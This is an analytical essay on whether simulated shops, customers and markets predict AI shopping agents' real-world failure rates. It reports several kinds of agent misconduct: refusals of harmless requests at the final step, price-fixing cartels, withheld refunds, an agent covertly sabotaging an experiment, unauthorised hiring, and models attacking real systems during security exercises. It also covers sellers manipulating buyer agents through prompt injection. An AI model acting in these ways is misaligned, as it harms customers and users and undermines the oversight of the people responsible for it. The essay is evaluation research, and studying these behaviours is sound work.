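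A judge that is equally lenient in both settings would understate both failure rates but might leave the difference between them about right. A judge that overlooked more mistakes on the messier live pages would be more worrying, because the live failure rate would then look too low. Having people check a sample of runs from both settings would help rule this out.

Most of the failures would also cost a user little or nothing. GPT-5 typically reached the right product, collection or cart but missed an exact requirement, such as using a certain filter or giving the final answer in the right form. Similar rates of these failures on copied and live shops don't establish that overspending or buying from an unapproved merchant would be equally common on both.

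No task tested a purchase. The shopping tasks ended once the right items were in the cart, and the agent was instructed not to click the checkout button. A live shop might add an unexpected charge or require a login after that point, and the comparison would not include it.

### Larger gaps on other copied websites

*WebHarbor* also compares scores on its copies of 15 popular websites with scores on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses the live versions of the same sites. All four agents did better on the copies:

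| Agent | Success on live sites | Success on copies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But the gaps between the agents differ a lot. Orchard-4B beat GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites and by only 3.8 on the copies. Someone who saw only the results from the copies might reasonably decide the difference was too small to matter.

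The agents failed less often on the copied shops than on the live ones, and the size of the gap varied by agent. GPT-5.1 failed on 25.3% of tasks on the copies and 44.1% on the live sites, about 1.7 times as high a rate. For Orchard-4B the ratio was 1.2. A developer therefore can't multiply failure rates from the copies by one fixed factor to get the live rates.

*WebHarbor* attributes the gap to changes in the live sites and restrictions on access. In its experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live benchmark, and website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. Outdated tasks are a flaw in the test, since a real user wouldn't ask for something the site no longer offers. But when a site blocks an agent, the agent has failed its user, although it spends no money.

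This comparison is weaker than the one between shops and their twins because *WebHarbor* reports only overall scores and doesn't match runs task by task. The different results are still easy to reconcile. Savadikar and colleagues created tasks for shops they had just copied, which avoids most outdated tasks, and blocked access isn't among the six failure patterns they list. Their experiment mostly isolates the effect of copying the pages, whereas the gap in *WebHarbor* also reflects the difficulty of accessing and navigating live sites. I expect an agent sent to an arbitrary shop to face both.

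There is better evidence that skills learned on copies carry over to live sites. *WebHarbor* describes a small model trained on copied websites, none of them among WebVoyager's 15 sites. It scored 81.2% on WebVoyager, compared with 74.1% for a model that started from the same point and trained on live sites. This somewhat eases the worry that agents trained in mock shops will mainly learn those shops' quirks. But simulated practice can make an agent better at live shopping even if its failure rate in simulation is still far below its live failure rate.

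### What happens near the final click

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real transactions by testing eight models on 144 live websites. The 153 everyday tasks included purchases, bookings and job applications. The software let the agent use each site normally but blocked the final request, such as the one that would place an order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 33.3%, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 6.5% of tasks.

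Zhang and colleagues note that these scores are far below the same models' results on established benchmarks, many of which use closed test sites. *ClawBench* also has different and probably harder tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the difference between copied and live websites. Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

The reasons for failure are more useful. Some agents got stuck at bot checks, and some refused harmless requests because the actions had real consequences. Six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation step and then didn't submit. If the user has authorised the purchase, that would count as a false refusal in PayBench. Tests on a copied shop that ends at the cart can't measure this behaviour, even if its pages are exact copies.

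Difficult pages can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), manipulative pop-ups tricked agents less often on copies of 26 real websites than on invented pages, mainly because the agents struggled with the more complex pages. In runs where an agent either fell for the trick or refused, it still fell for it more than 70% of the time. A shopping agent could have a low rate of unsafe actions in live shops because it rarely gets as far as paying. That rate might rise as the agent gets better at using websites.

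Some newer test sites restore complications of live sites that copies leave out. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to generated websites, and *TimeWarp* (2026) offers several versions of the same site to test how agents handle design changes. Both seem like sensible additions to a shopping sandbox, but researchers would still have to run agents on live sites to find out whether these features bring sandbox failure rates closer to live ones.

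### Why separate benchmarks are a poor substitute

Benchmarks that use copies of sites usually differ from those that use live sites in their tasks, judges and agent setups too, so simulation may not explain all of the difference in scores.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Four of them succeeded about 30% of the time and the best, OpenAI's Operator, reached 61.3%, whereas developers had been reporting scores close to 90% on another benchmark, WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live websites, so a move from simulated to live sites can't explain the gap.

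Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's tasks were too easy and its automatic grading too lenient. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A shopping test on a live website is therefore still unrealistic if its tasks have shortcuts. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator's most common errors involved filtering and sorting. It also often overlooked numerical limits or dates, and an agent that overlooks a price limit can overspend in either a copied or a live shop.

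A benchmark of copied sites isn't necessarily easier than a live one. The best model in *REAL*'s main comparison completed only 41% of its 112 tasks, while people given three minutes per task completed 96%. The ranking of agents can also reverse between benchmarks. *REAL* reports 42.9% for Anthropic's computer-use agent and 7.1% for OpenAI's computer-using model, which powers Operator. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, Operator scored slightly higher than Anthropic's agent, 61.3% to 56.3%. The tasks and setups differ too much to attribute the reversal to the copying, but anyone who used *REAL* to choose an agent for the live tasks would have rejected the one that did best on them.

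An agent's setup and the rules for counting runs can affect its score as much as whether the sites are copies or live. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 42.3% on the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web, while *WebHarbor* quotes another team's score of 57.7%. The higher figure excludes invalid trials, such as those that ran into a CAPTCHA.

That exclusion could have a large effect. *WebHarbor*'s small model scores 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web when invalid trials are left out. If bot detection blocked 38% of all tasks and each counted as a failure, the score would fall to about 44%. The 70.4% score is a better estimate of the model's ability to use a website, while 44% is closer to what a user would experience. A comparison with copied shops should report both, because the copies have no bot detection and can only predict the higher score.

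### A different prediction: how human shoppers behave

*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), also from Shopify, tested whether agents acting as shoppers could predict how a new shop design would affect the share of human visitors who add something to their cart. The storefronts were live, and only the customers were simulated.

For each of 50 shops, 600 agents with buyer profiles based on past traffic browsed the old and new designs. The agents correctly predicted whether the human add-to-cart rate would rise or fall in 77% of the shops (95% interval: 66% to 87%). The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.55. Agents that read only the text of the pages got the direction right in 70% of shops. The intervals overlap, but the difference suggests that a text-only mock shop may leave out things that affect buying decisions.

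These results could help a shop owner choose a design, but they don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes when buying for a user. The results also depended heavily on information about real customers. When Li, Malik and colleagues removed the buyer profiles and kept only the shopping goals, the agents got the direction right in 44% of shops, and the correlation fell to 0.02.

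## Simulated customers and suppliers compared with real people

Even an exact copy of a shop's pages leaves out its customers and suppliers. Customers haggle and complain, suppliers deliver late, and some of them lie. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested agents with simulated and real people. It built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, and then gave agents real vending machines, a store and a café to manage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both made money in Vending-Bench 2, the newer version, but lost money in a real business.

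The real businesses differ from the simulated one in so many ways that their losses are weak evidence about how accurate the simulation is, even though they look like a clear failure of transfer. The agents' individual mistakes are more informative. Two studies from 2026 offer a much cleaner comparison, because they kept the task and the agent the same and replaced only the simulated customer with a human.

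### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench, the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, keep track of deliveries, fill the machine and set prices. All the suppliers and buyers are simulated. In the original version, the buyers react to prices but don't talk to the agent.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished the original simulation with a net worth of $2,217.93, compared with $906.86 for OpenAI's o3-mini and $844.05 for a person doing the same job. But in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its orders had arrived before they had, tried to close the business, and then contacted the FBI about the daily fee. According to The Decoder, every model had runs that derailed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in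 a "meltdown" loop.

Vending-Bench 2 makes the simulated people harder to deal with. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

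Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three AI agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so a simulated counterparty can be unreliable.

A final balance doesn't measure how often an agent fails, however, because it combines good decisions, mistakes and luck into one number, and some kinds of misconduct raise it. An agent that refuses a refund it owes will end the year richer, whether or not it refused because it suspected the customer was simulated. Two agents could also finish with $5,000 each, one after a year of steady trading and the other after several expensive errors and one very profitable product. Neither balance shows how often an agent will overpay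 a supplier.

### Claude runs a shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, and staff could message it on Slack to ask for products or complain.

The shop lost money. The biggest single drop came after staff started ordering tungsten cubes, partly as a joke. The agent bought a lot of the cubes, quoted prices without checking its costs, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

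Staff also talked the agent into discounts, some after it had quoted a price, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that models behave very differently in real life than in simulation. He attributed this mainly to human customers, who could interact with the agent and create "strange scenarios" that the simulation lacked. His explanation fits the mistakes well, because a simulated buyer who can't send messages can't ask for a discount, so an agent's willingness to grant one would never affect its score.

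The comparison is still rough. The simulated scores that PYMNTS quotes are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The customers were also unusual, since many of them tried to make the agent misbehave.

Part of the real shop was simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs employees also restocked the fridge. The experiment therefore tested the agent with real customers but not with a real supplier. A real supplier might have been slower, less honest or less patient than Andon Labs, which had an incentive to keep the experiment going.

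### Better margins and the same weakness

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent got better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions now required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

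Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both also cost the shop revenue, so counting only discounts would have made the safeguard look more effective than it was. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied.

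It is also unclear how much of the fall in discounts came from changes in the agents, because Anthropic mentions that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. If staff ask for 100 undeserved discounts in one month and get 50, then ask for 20 the next month and get 10, the number of discounts falls by 80%, but the agent still grants half of the requests. Anthropic would need to publish the number of attempts as well as the number of discounts to show whether the agents had become harder to persuade.

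Staff found other tricks that still worked:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead. Both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, the agent tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.
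- During a vote on the chief executive's name, a staff member claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company backed one option. The agent accepted this, and then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

Anthropic then gave the system to *Wall Street Journal* journalists to test it with hostile users outside its control. According to the summary in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

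Results in the office and the newsroom were very different, although both had real customers. The agent's configuration may explain part of the difference, since the reporters tried setups from both phases, but the customers probably explain more. There is no single "real" failure rate for a simulation to predict. A good simulation of Anthropic's office, where customers had grown bored of asking for discounts, would have greatly underestimated the failure rate in the newsroom. Most shops would presumably have fewer customers trying to trick the agent than either did, although a public shop known to give things away might soon attract more.

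### Half a million dollars of pretend losses

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers more than 500 users, six language models and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened. At every location, people typically tried to fool the agent several times a day.

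The worst episode involved Claude Sonnet 4 and a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. One customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Another ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40 of revenue.

Nobody lost half a million dollars. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders, and it's hard to believe the customer expected a truck. People may have pushed this far because they knew it was a game and that nobody would be hurt. The machines had real customers and payments settled, but the most spectacular failures never reached the payment stage. They still count as failures, since a company bound by its agent's promises could lose a lot of money, but they can't be added up as losses.

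Human checks stopped other failures before they took effect. One agent wrote to MIT to ask about licensing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget, and a human reviewer stopped the email. In Project Vend's second phase, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve every purchase. Such checks would make an agent look safer than it would be alone if researchers counted only completed bad purchases and not bad attempts. The report on the seven machines gives examples of both but no rate for either.

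Some failures appeared in both the simulation and the real machines. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent threats that escalated to "total quantum nuclear legal intervention". Later, in a real office, an agent filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" when Andon Labs was slow to respond while customers waited for refunds. The simulation hadn't revealed the $1 Cybertruck, because simulated buyers in the original version couldn't ask for one.

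### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. Observer reports that the company leased a San Francisco store for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a company card and $100,000. The agent hired contractors and two full-time employees, chose the stock and set the prices. The store opened in April.

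The store's balance fell from about $100,000 in March to $66,612 on 22 June, a drop that includes rent. The agent estimated that the store cost about $14,300 a month to run and brought in $6,000 to $8,000. Soon after the store opened, the agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. But in September the store was still losing money, and an account of a visit, linked from Slashdot, reports no customers there.

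Rent explains most of this loss. Three or four monthly payments would come to between $22,500 and $30,000, about 67% to 90% of the fall in the balance. The human founders, not the agent, took on the lease. The rent is about $247 a day, compared with a $2 daily fee in the original simulation, so an agent could run both businesses equally well and still make a profit in the simulation and a heavy loss in the real one.

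The Stockholm café lost about $6,000 while it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, before Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that, during the reporter's visit, a screen inside the café showed a much larger drop since mid-March, from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486, or 94%.

The two figures probably measure different things. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café opened only in mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left by May. Most of the money was gone within weeks of opening, which suggests that much of it paid for setup. The lease required a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). If that came out of the same budget, it would account for about half of the drop in funds, and a landlord would normally return it.

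The café also shows why swapping models in a running business is a poor way to compare them. The reporter says the agent went from flexible to a busybody that double-checks how much of everything is left, and a barista thought the switch to GPT-5.5 had caused the change. Yet most of the menu was unavailable that day. GPT-5.5 may have caused the shortages, but it had also taken over a business with very little cash left to buy stock.

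### What the profits can and can't tell us

| | Vending-Bench 2 | San Francisco store | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 |
| Attempts | Five simulated years per model | One, still running in September 2026 | One, still running in June 2026 |
| Customers and suppliers | Simulated | Real | Real |
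| Employees | None | Two | Two baristas |
| Result | Both models made a profit | Balance down about $33,000 by 22 June | About $6,000 lost under Gemini |

Each business was tried only once, so nobody can tell how much of the result was luck. The location might have been poor, or press coverage might have made the opening weeks unusually busy. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the store has any clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. That is a bit harsh, but a shop that people visit because an AI runs it has unusual customers.

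The agents were also set up differently. Each real business has a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). A model's score in Vending-Bench 2 doesn't measure how well that whole system works.

The real shop also had no human baseline. Andon Labs had a person attempt the original simulation, but no human manager got the same $100,000, lease and three months. Many new shops lose money at first, and a competent person might also have lost $33,000, so it isn't clear that the agent did badly.

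The agents' specific mistakes are better evidence, because high rent can't cause them. In its first two weeks, the café's agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Later it booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

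*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent at the San Francisco store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of its own lateness policy. The dismissal may well have been justified, but the relevant failure for a comparison with the simulation is that the agent forgot its policy.

Forgotten orders and misread deliveries were among the main failures in the original Vending-Bench. So the simulation seems to have predicted some kinds of failure fairly well, particularly those caused by poor memory over long periods. It did much worse on failures that start with a person asking for something unreasonable. This judgement is based on anecdotes, and Andon Labs would need to count the failures in both settings to confirm it. The company could also replay real customers' messages to the same model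 in simulation, which would remove many of the other differences between the two settings.

### Replacing only the customer

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, makes a cleaner comparison possible. The agent works for an invented retailer or airline. It has a customer database, tools for changing orders and bookings, and a policy that it must follow. A second language model plays the customer, using a short script such as "return the air purifier". At the end, software checks whether the database is in the right state. Researchers can give the script to a human instead and leave everything else unchanged.

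Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with simulated customers across 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, failed in 36.4% of conversations with people and 22.2% with the most lenient simulator, so its failure rate with people was about 1.6 times as high. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the task easier than people did.

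This may be because GPT-4o writes more fully and politely than real customers do. A person returning an air purifier typed a name and postcode with no punctuation, made a mistake with the login details and, when asked which order it was, answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences and volunteered that it wanted the refund through PayPal. The person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. Across all the tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

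It would be natural to conclude that simulators need to sound more human. The evidence for that is weak. Zhou and colleagues measured how far each simulator's success rates were from people's using a calibration error:

error = Σ (share of tasks at difficulty level b) × |success with simulator at b − success with people at b|

On this measure, separate groups of people differed by 8.1 percentage points. Of the 16 simulators in the main results, GPT-4o had the lowest error, at 9.6 points, although its writing style was among the least human. GPT-5.1's style was closer to people's, but its error was 17.2 points.

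In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated. It became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. A simulated customer has to cause the same mistakes as a real one to predict failure rates, and sounding like a real customer doesn't guarantee that.

The 14-point gap may understate the difference between simulated and real customers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. This is sensible quality control, but it can remove careless and confused people, whom the simulated customers already lack. The participants were also acting. Someone who has actually lost $200 may be less patient than someone paid to pretend, or may check the agent's answer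 more carefully.

### When the average is right and the details are wrong

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison using GPT-4o as the agent and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 retail tasks based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from no successes to five, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design.

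With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2%, about five points lower than with the simulator. This gap was small because errors at different difficulty levels partly cancelled out, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%.

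The first of those gaps is probably exaggerated. A task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks failed only by chance. A second set of runs with the same simulator would probably have produced some successes too. Chance can't easily explain the second gap, though. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time across all 115 retail tasks with this simulator, so on tasks chosen for a 60% result it should, if anything, do slightly better the second time. This is still weak evidence, because there were only three tasks at each level.

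The agent's success rate also depended on who the customer was. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly what the simulator predicted, but on only 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A shop that relied on the simulated rate would therefore overestimate how often the agent succeeds for the second group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

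Changing the model that simulated the customer mattered about as much as changing the customer. GPT-4o succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and on 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer could raise the success rate by about nine points without changing the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each type and decided who was to blame:

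| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | Human customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is about 31 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the kinds of failure in GPT-5's runs on live and copied shops. The two comparisons use different categories, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but people seem harder to copy than web pages. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would work on the agent's execution, but with human customers the bigger problem was coping with people who misunderstood the task or did only part of it.

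Both studies depend on τ-bench's automatic scoring, which often differs from the customer's judgment. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Given the 63.6% success rate, the score and the customer's judgment differed in nearly half of all conversations.

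Software checks and customer ratings can both be wrong. The software can fail an agent that solved the problem in a different way, and a happy customer may not have noticed that the agent refunded the wrong card. The database is probably the better guide to mistakes with money, but a study of whether simulated results predict real ones should report both measures.

Neither study gave human customers more than one agent, so we can't tell from them whether people and simulators would rank agents in the same order, which is what a developer choosing between agents most needs to know. τ-bench also has no customers trying to get free goods. The human participants followed scripts written for honest customers, whereas Anthropic's staff and the journalists were mostly trying to cheat. A real shop would get some mixture of honest and dishonest customers, in proportions that neither kind of test measures.

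### A simulated market with dishonest sellers

Sellers can also manipulate an agent that buys things. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation released in November 2025, customer agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay, while business agents describe their services and make offers. To test manipulation, Microsoft's researchers gave some businesses dishonest tactics, such as fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection.

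The results depended heavily on the model. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic.

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 when it ran one of Andon Labs' vending machines. This doesn't contradict the simulated result, since the model was a customer facing a fixed set of tricks in the simulated market, but a shopkeeper in the office, where people could keep talking, watch what worked and try again. Still, a user who saw only the simulated result might reasonably have thought the model was hard to manipulate.

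Magentic Marketplace has no live counterpart yet, so its rates of manipulation could be too high or too low. Real sellers can keep changing their tactics until something works, which would make them more dangerous than simulated ones. But they also have reputations to protect, and payment companies can cut them off, so most may never try prompt injection. A live test would have to measure how often agents meet manipulative sellers, which the simulation's designers set by hand, as well as how often agents fall for the manipulation.

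## Whether the agent believes the money is real

A language model owns no money, so a bad purchase costs it nothing. When an agent buys the $50 charger, the model reads the checkout page and returns an action, such as a click on "Pay". If a mock shop and a real one gave the model exactly the same text and images, it would make the same choices equally often in both, whether or not a payment settled afterwards. Real money can therefore change an agent's behaviour only through cues in the text or images, such as a well-known shop's name or an instruction that mentions a test.

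A model shows simulation awareness when it gives signs of believing that its surroundings are simulated or a test. This belief can distort a simulated failure rate in either direction. If the model thinks someone is grading it, it may keep to a spending limit more carefully than it would in a real shop, which makes the simulated rate too low. It may also take more liberties if it thinks the customers and money are invented, because nobody can get hurt, and that makes the rate too high. Most simulations are also tests, so a model may hold both beliefs, and we can't tell which effect is stronger just from knowing that it has noticed the simulation.

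The agent's belief can also be wrong. If an agent mistakes a real shop for a simulation, it could do things to real customers that it would otherwise do only in simulations.

### Cartels and unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway" (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

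Those are small numbers. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But email volume doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because after allowing for it, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

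The gap in refunds is larger. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six runs in which agents ran competing machines, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. These totals depend on how many customers had a valid claim, so they aren't failure rates. But differences in valid claims can't easily explain a 77-fold gap. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty.

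Opus 5 was right about the penalty. Agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody acted on the reports. If Opus 5 ignored the refunds because the customers weren't real, it might pay real customers what it owes them. But if it did so because nobody enforced them, it might also ignore refunds in any real shop with weak oversight.

The instruction to make more money than the other agents probably also contributed to the misconduct. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders say the misconduct stopped when they told models they would be scored only on ethics, and that milder wordings partly reduced it. In Anthropic's office shop, by contrast, Claude models gave out refunds and store credit too freely. Those were older models with no rivals to beat, and real people were pressing them for favours.

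Claude Opus 4.8 shows how awareness of a simulation can make the same model behave better or worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model joining a price-fixing deal after reasoning that the simulation let competitors message each other and didn't seem to forbid coordination. At another point, the model turned down a similar deal as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it refused such deals to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well only to avoid a penalty in the simulation could behave worse in a real shop if it expects nobody to check.

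### Why awareness can't explain everything

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in simulation, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. If the model would do anything once it believed nobody was real, it should have committed the fraud too. Andon Labs acknowledges this problem and suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, since quiet collusion is harder to spot than outright fraud. The company calls this explanation speculative. Another possibility is that Anthropic trained the model more thoroughly against fraud than against price-fixing.

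Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it in the same run. So even when a model mentions the simulation in its written reasoning, its belief that it's in one may not have caused what it did next. The model might have done the same thing anyway and used the simulation as an excuse.

Comparing runs in which a model does and doesn't write that it might be in a test doesn't settle whether that suspicion affects its behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated job at an AI company, where they could secretly sabotage an experiment they objected to. In 12 of its 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%).

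With 20 runs, the margin of error on the difference is about 45 percentage points, so a difference this small doesn't rule out a large effect. The model may also have suspected a test in the other eight runs without writing it down. Lynch and colleagues note that Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion more often than any other model and was almost the only one that sabotaged covertly, and they can't rule out that both have the same cause.

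### Experiments that change the belief

A better test changes only whether the model believes the money is real. Andon Labs has tried a simple version that comes close to this. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Latent Space that when the company added a line to Vending-Bench telling the agent that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody, the agent behaved worse. This fits the idea that models behave worse when they think nobody can get hurt. But Backlund gives no figures, and the agent could have read the line as permission to misbehave.

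Anthropic has published much more detailed experiments, but they concern computer security, not shopping. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic had said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured continuing.

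Anthropic's researchers tested how much the belief mattered by going back to points in the records of three incidents, changing what the model had just seen or written, and letting it continue many times. They used different measures of carrying on for different models, so the percentages can be compared only within each model.

| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
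| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A flat statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | "This is simulated" added to its reasoning | 100% |
| | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning | 86% |
| | "This is real" added to its reasoning | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
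| | A record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| | A direct prohibition from the user | 0% |

Signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The flat statement stopped the original plan, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Making a mock shop's pages more realistic might likewise lead an agent to write that the money could be real without making it spend more carefully.

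Belief seems to have had a much stronger effect on the research model. But the researchers put the statement into the model's own reasoning, which is more forceful than anything a checkout page would do. Even the neutral sentence seems to have made the model stop slightly more often, though that could be noise.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made little difference, but it did respond to information about whether it had permission. For a shopping agent, a clear rule about approved merchants could similarly matter more than whether the agent believes the shop is real.

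The effect of a message can also fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers reminded it which systems were in scope just before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came between the reminder and the action. The reminder was about permission, but I expect the effect of a line such as "this card is real" to fade similarly if the line appears only at the start of a long shopping session.

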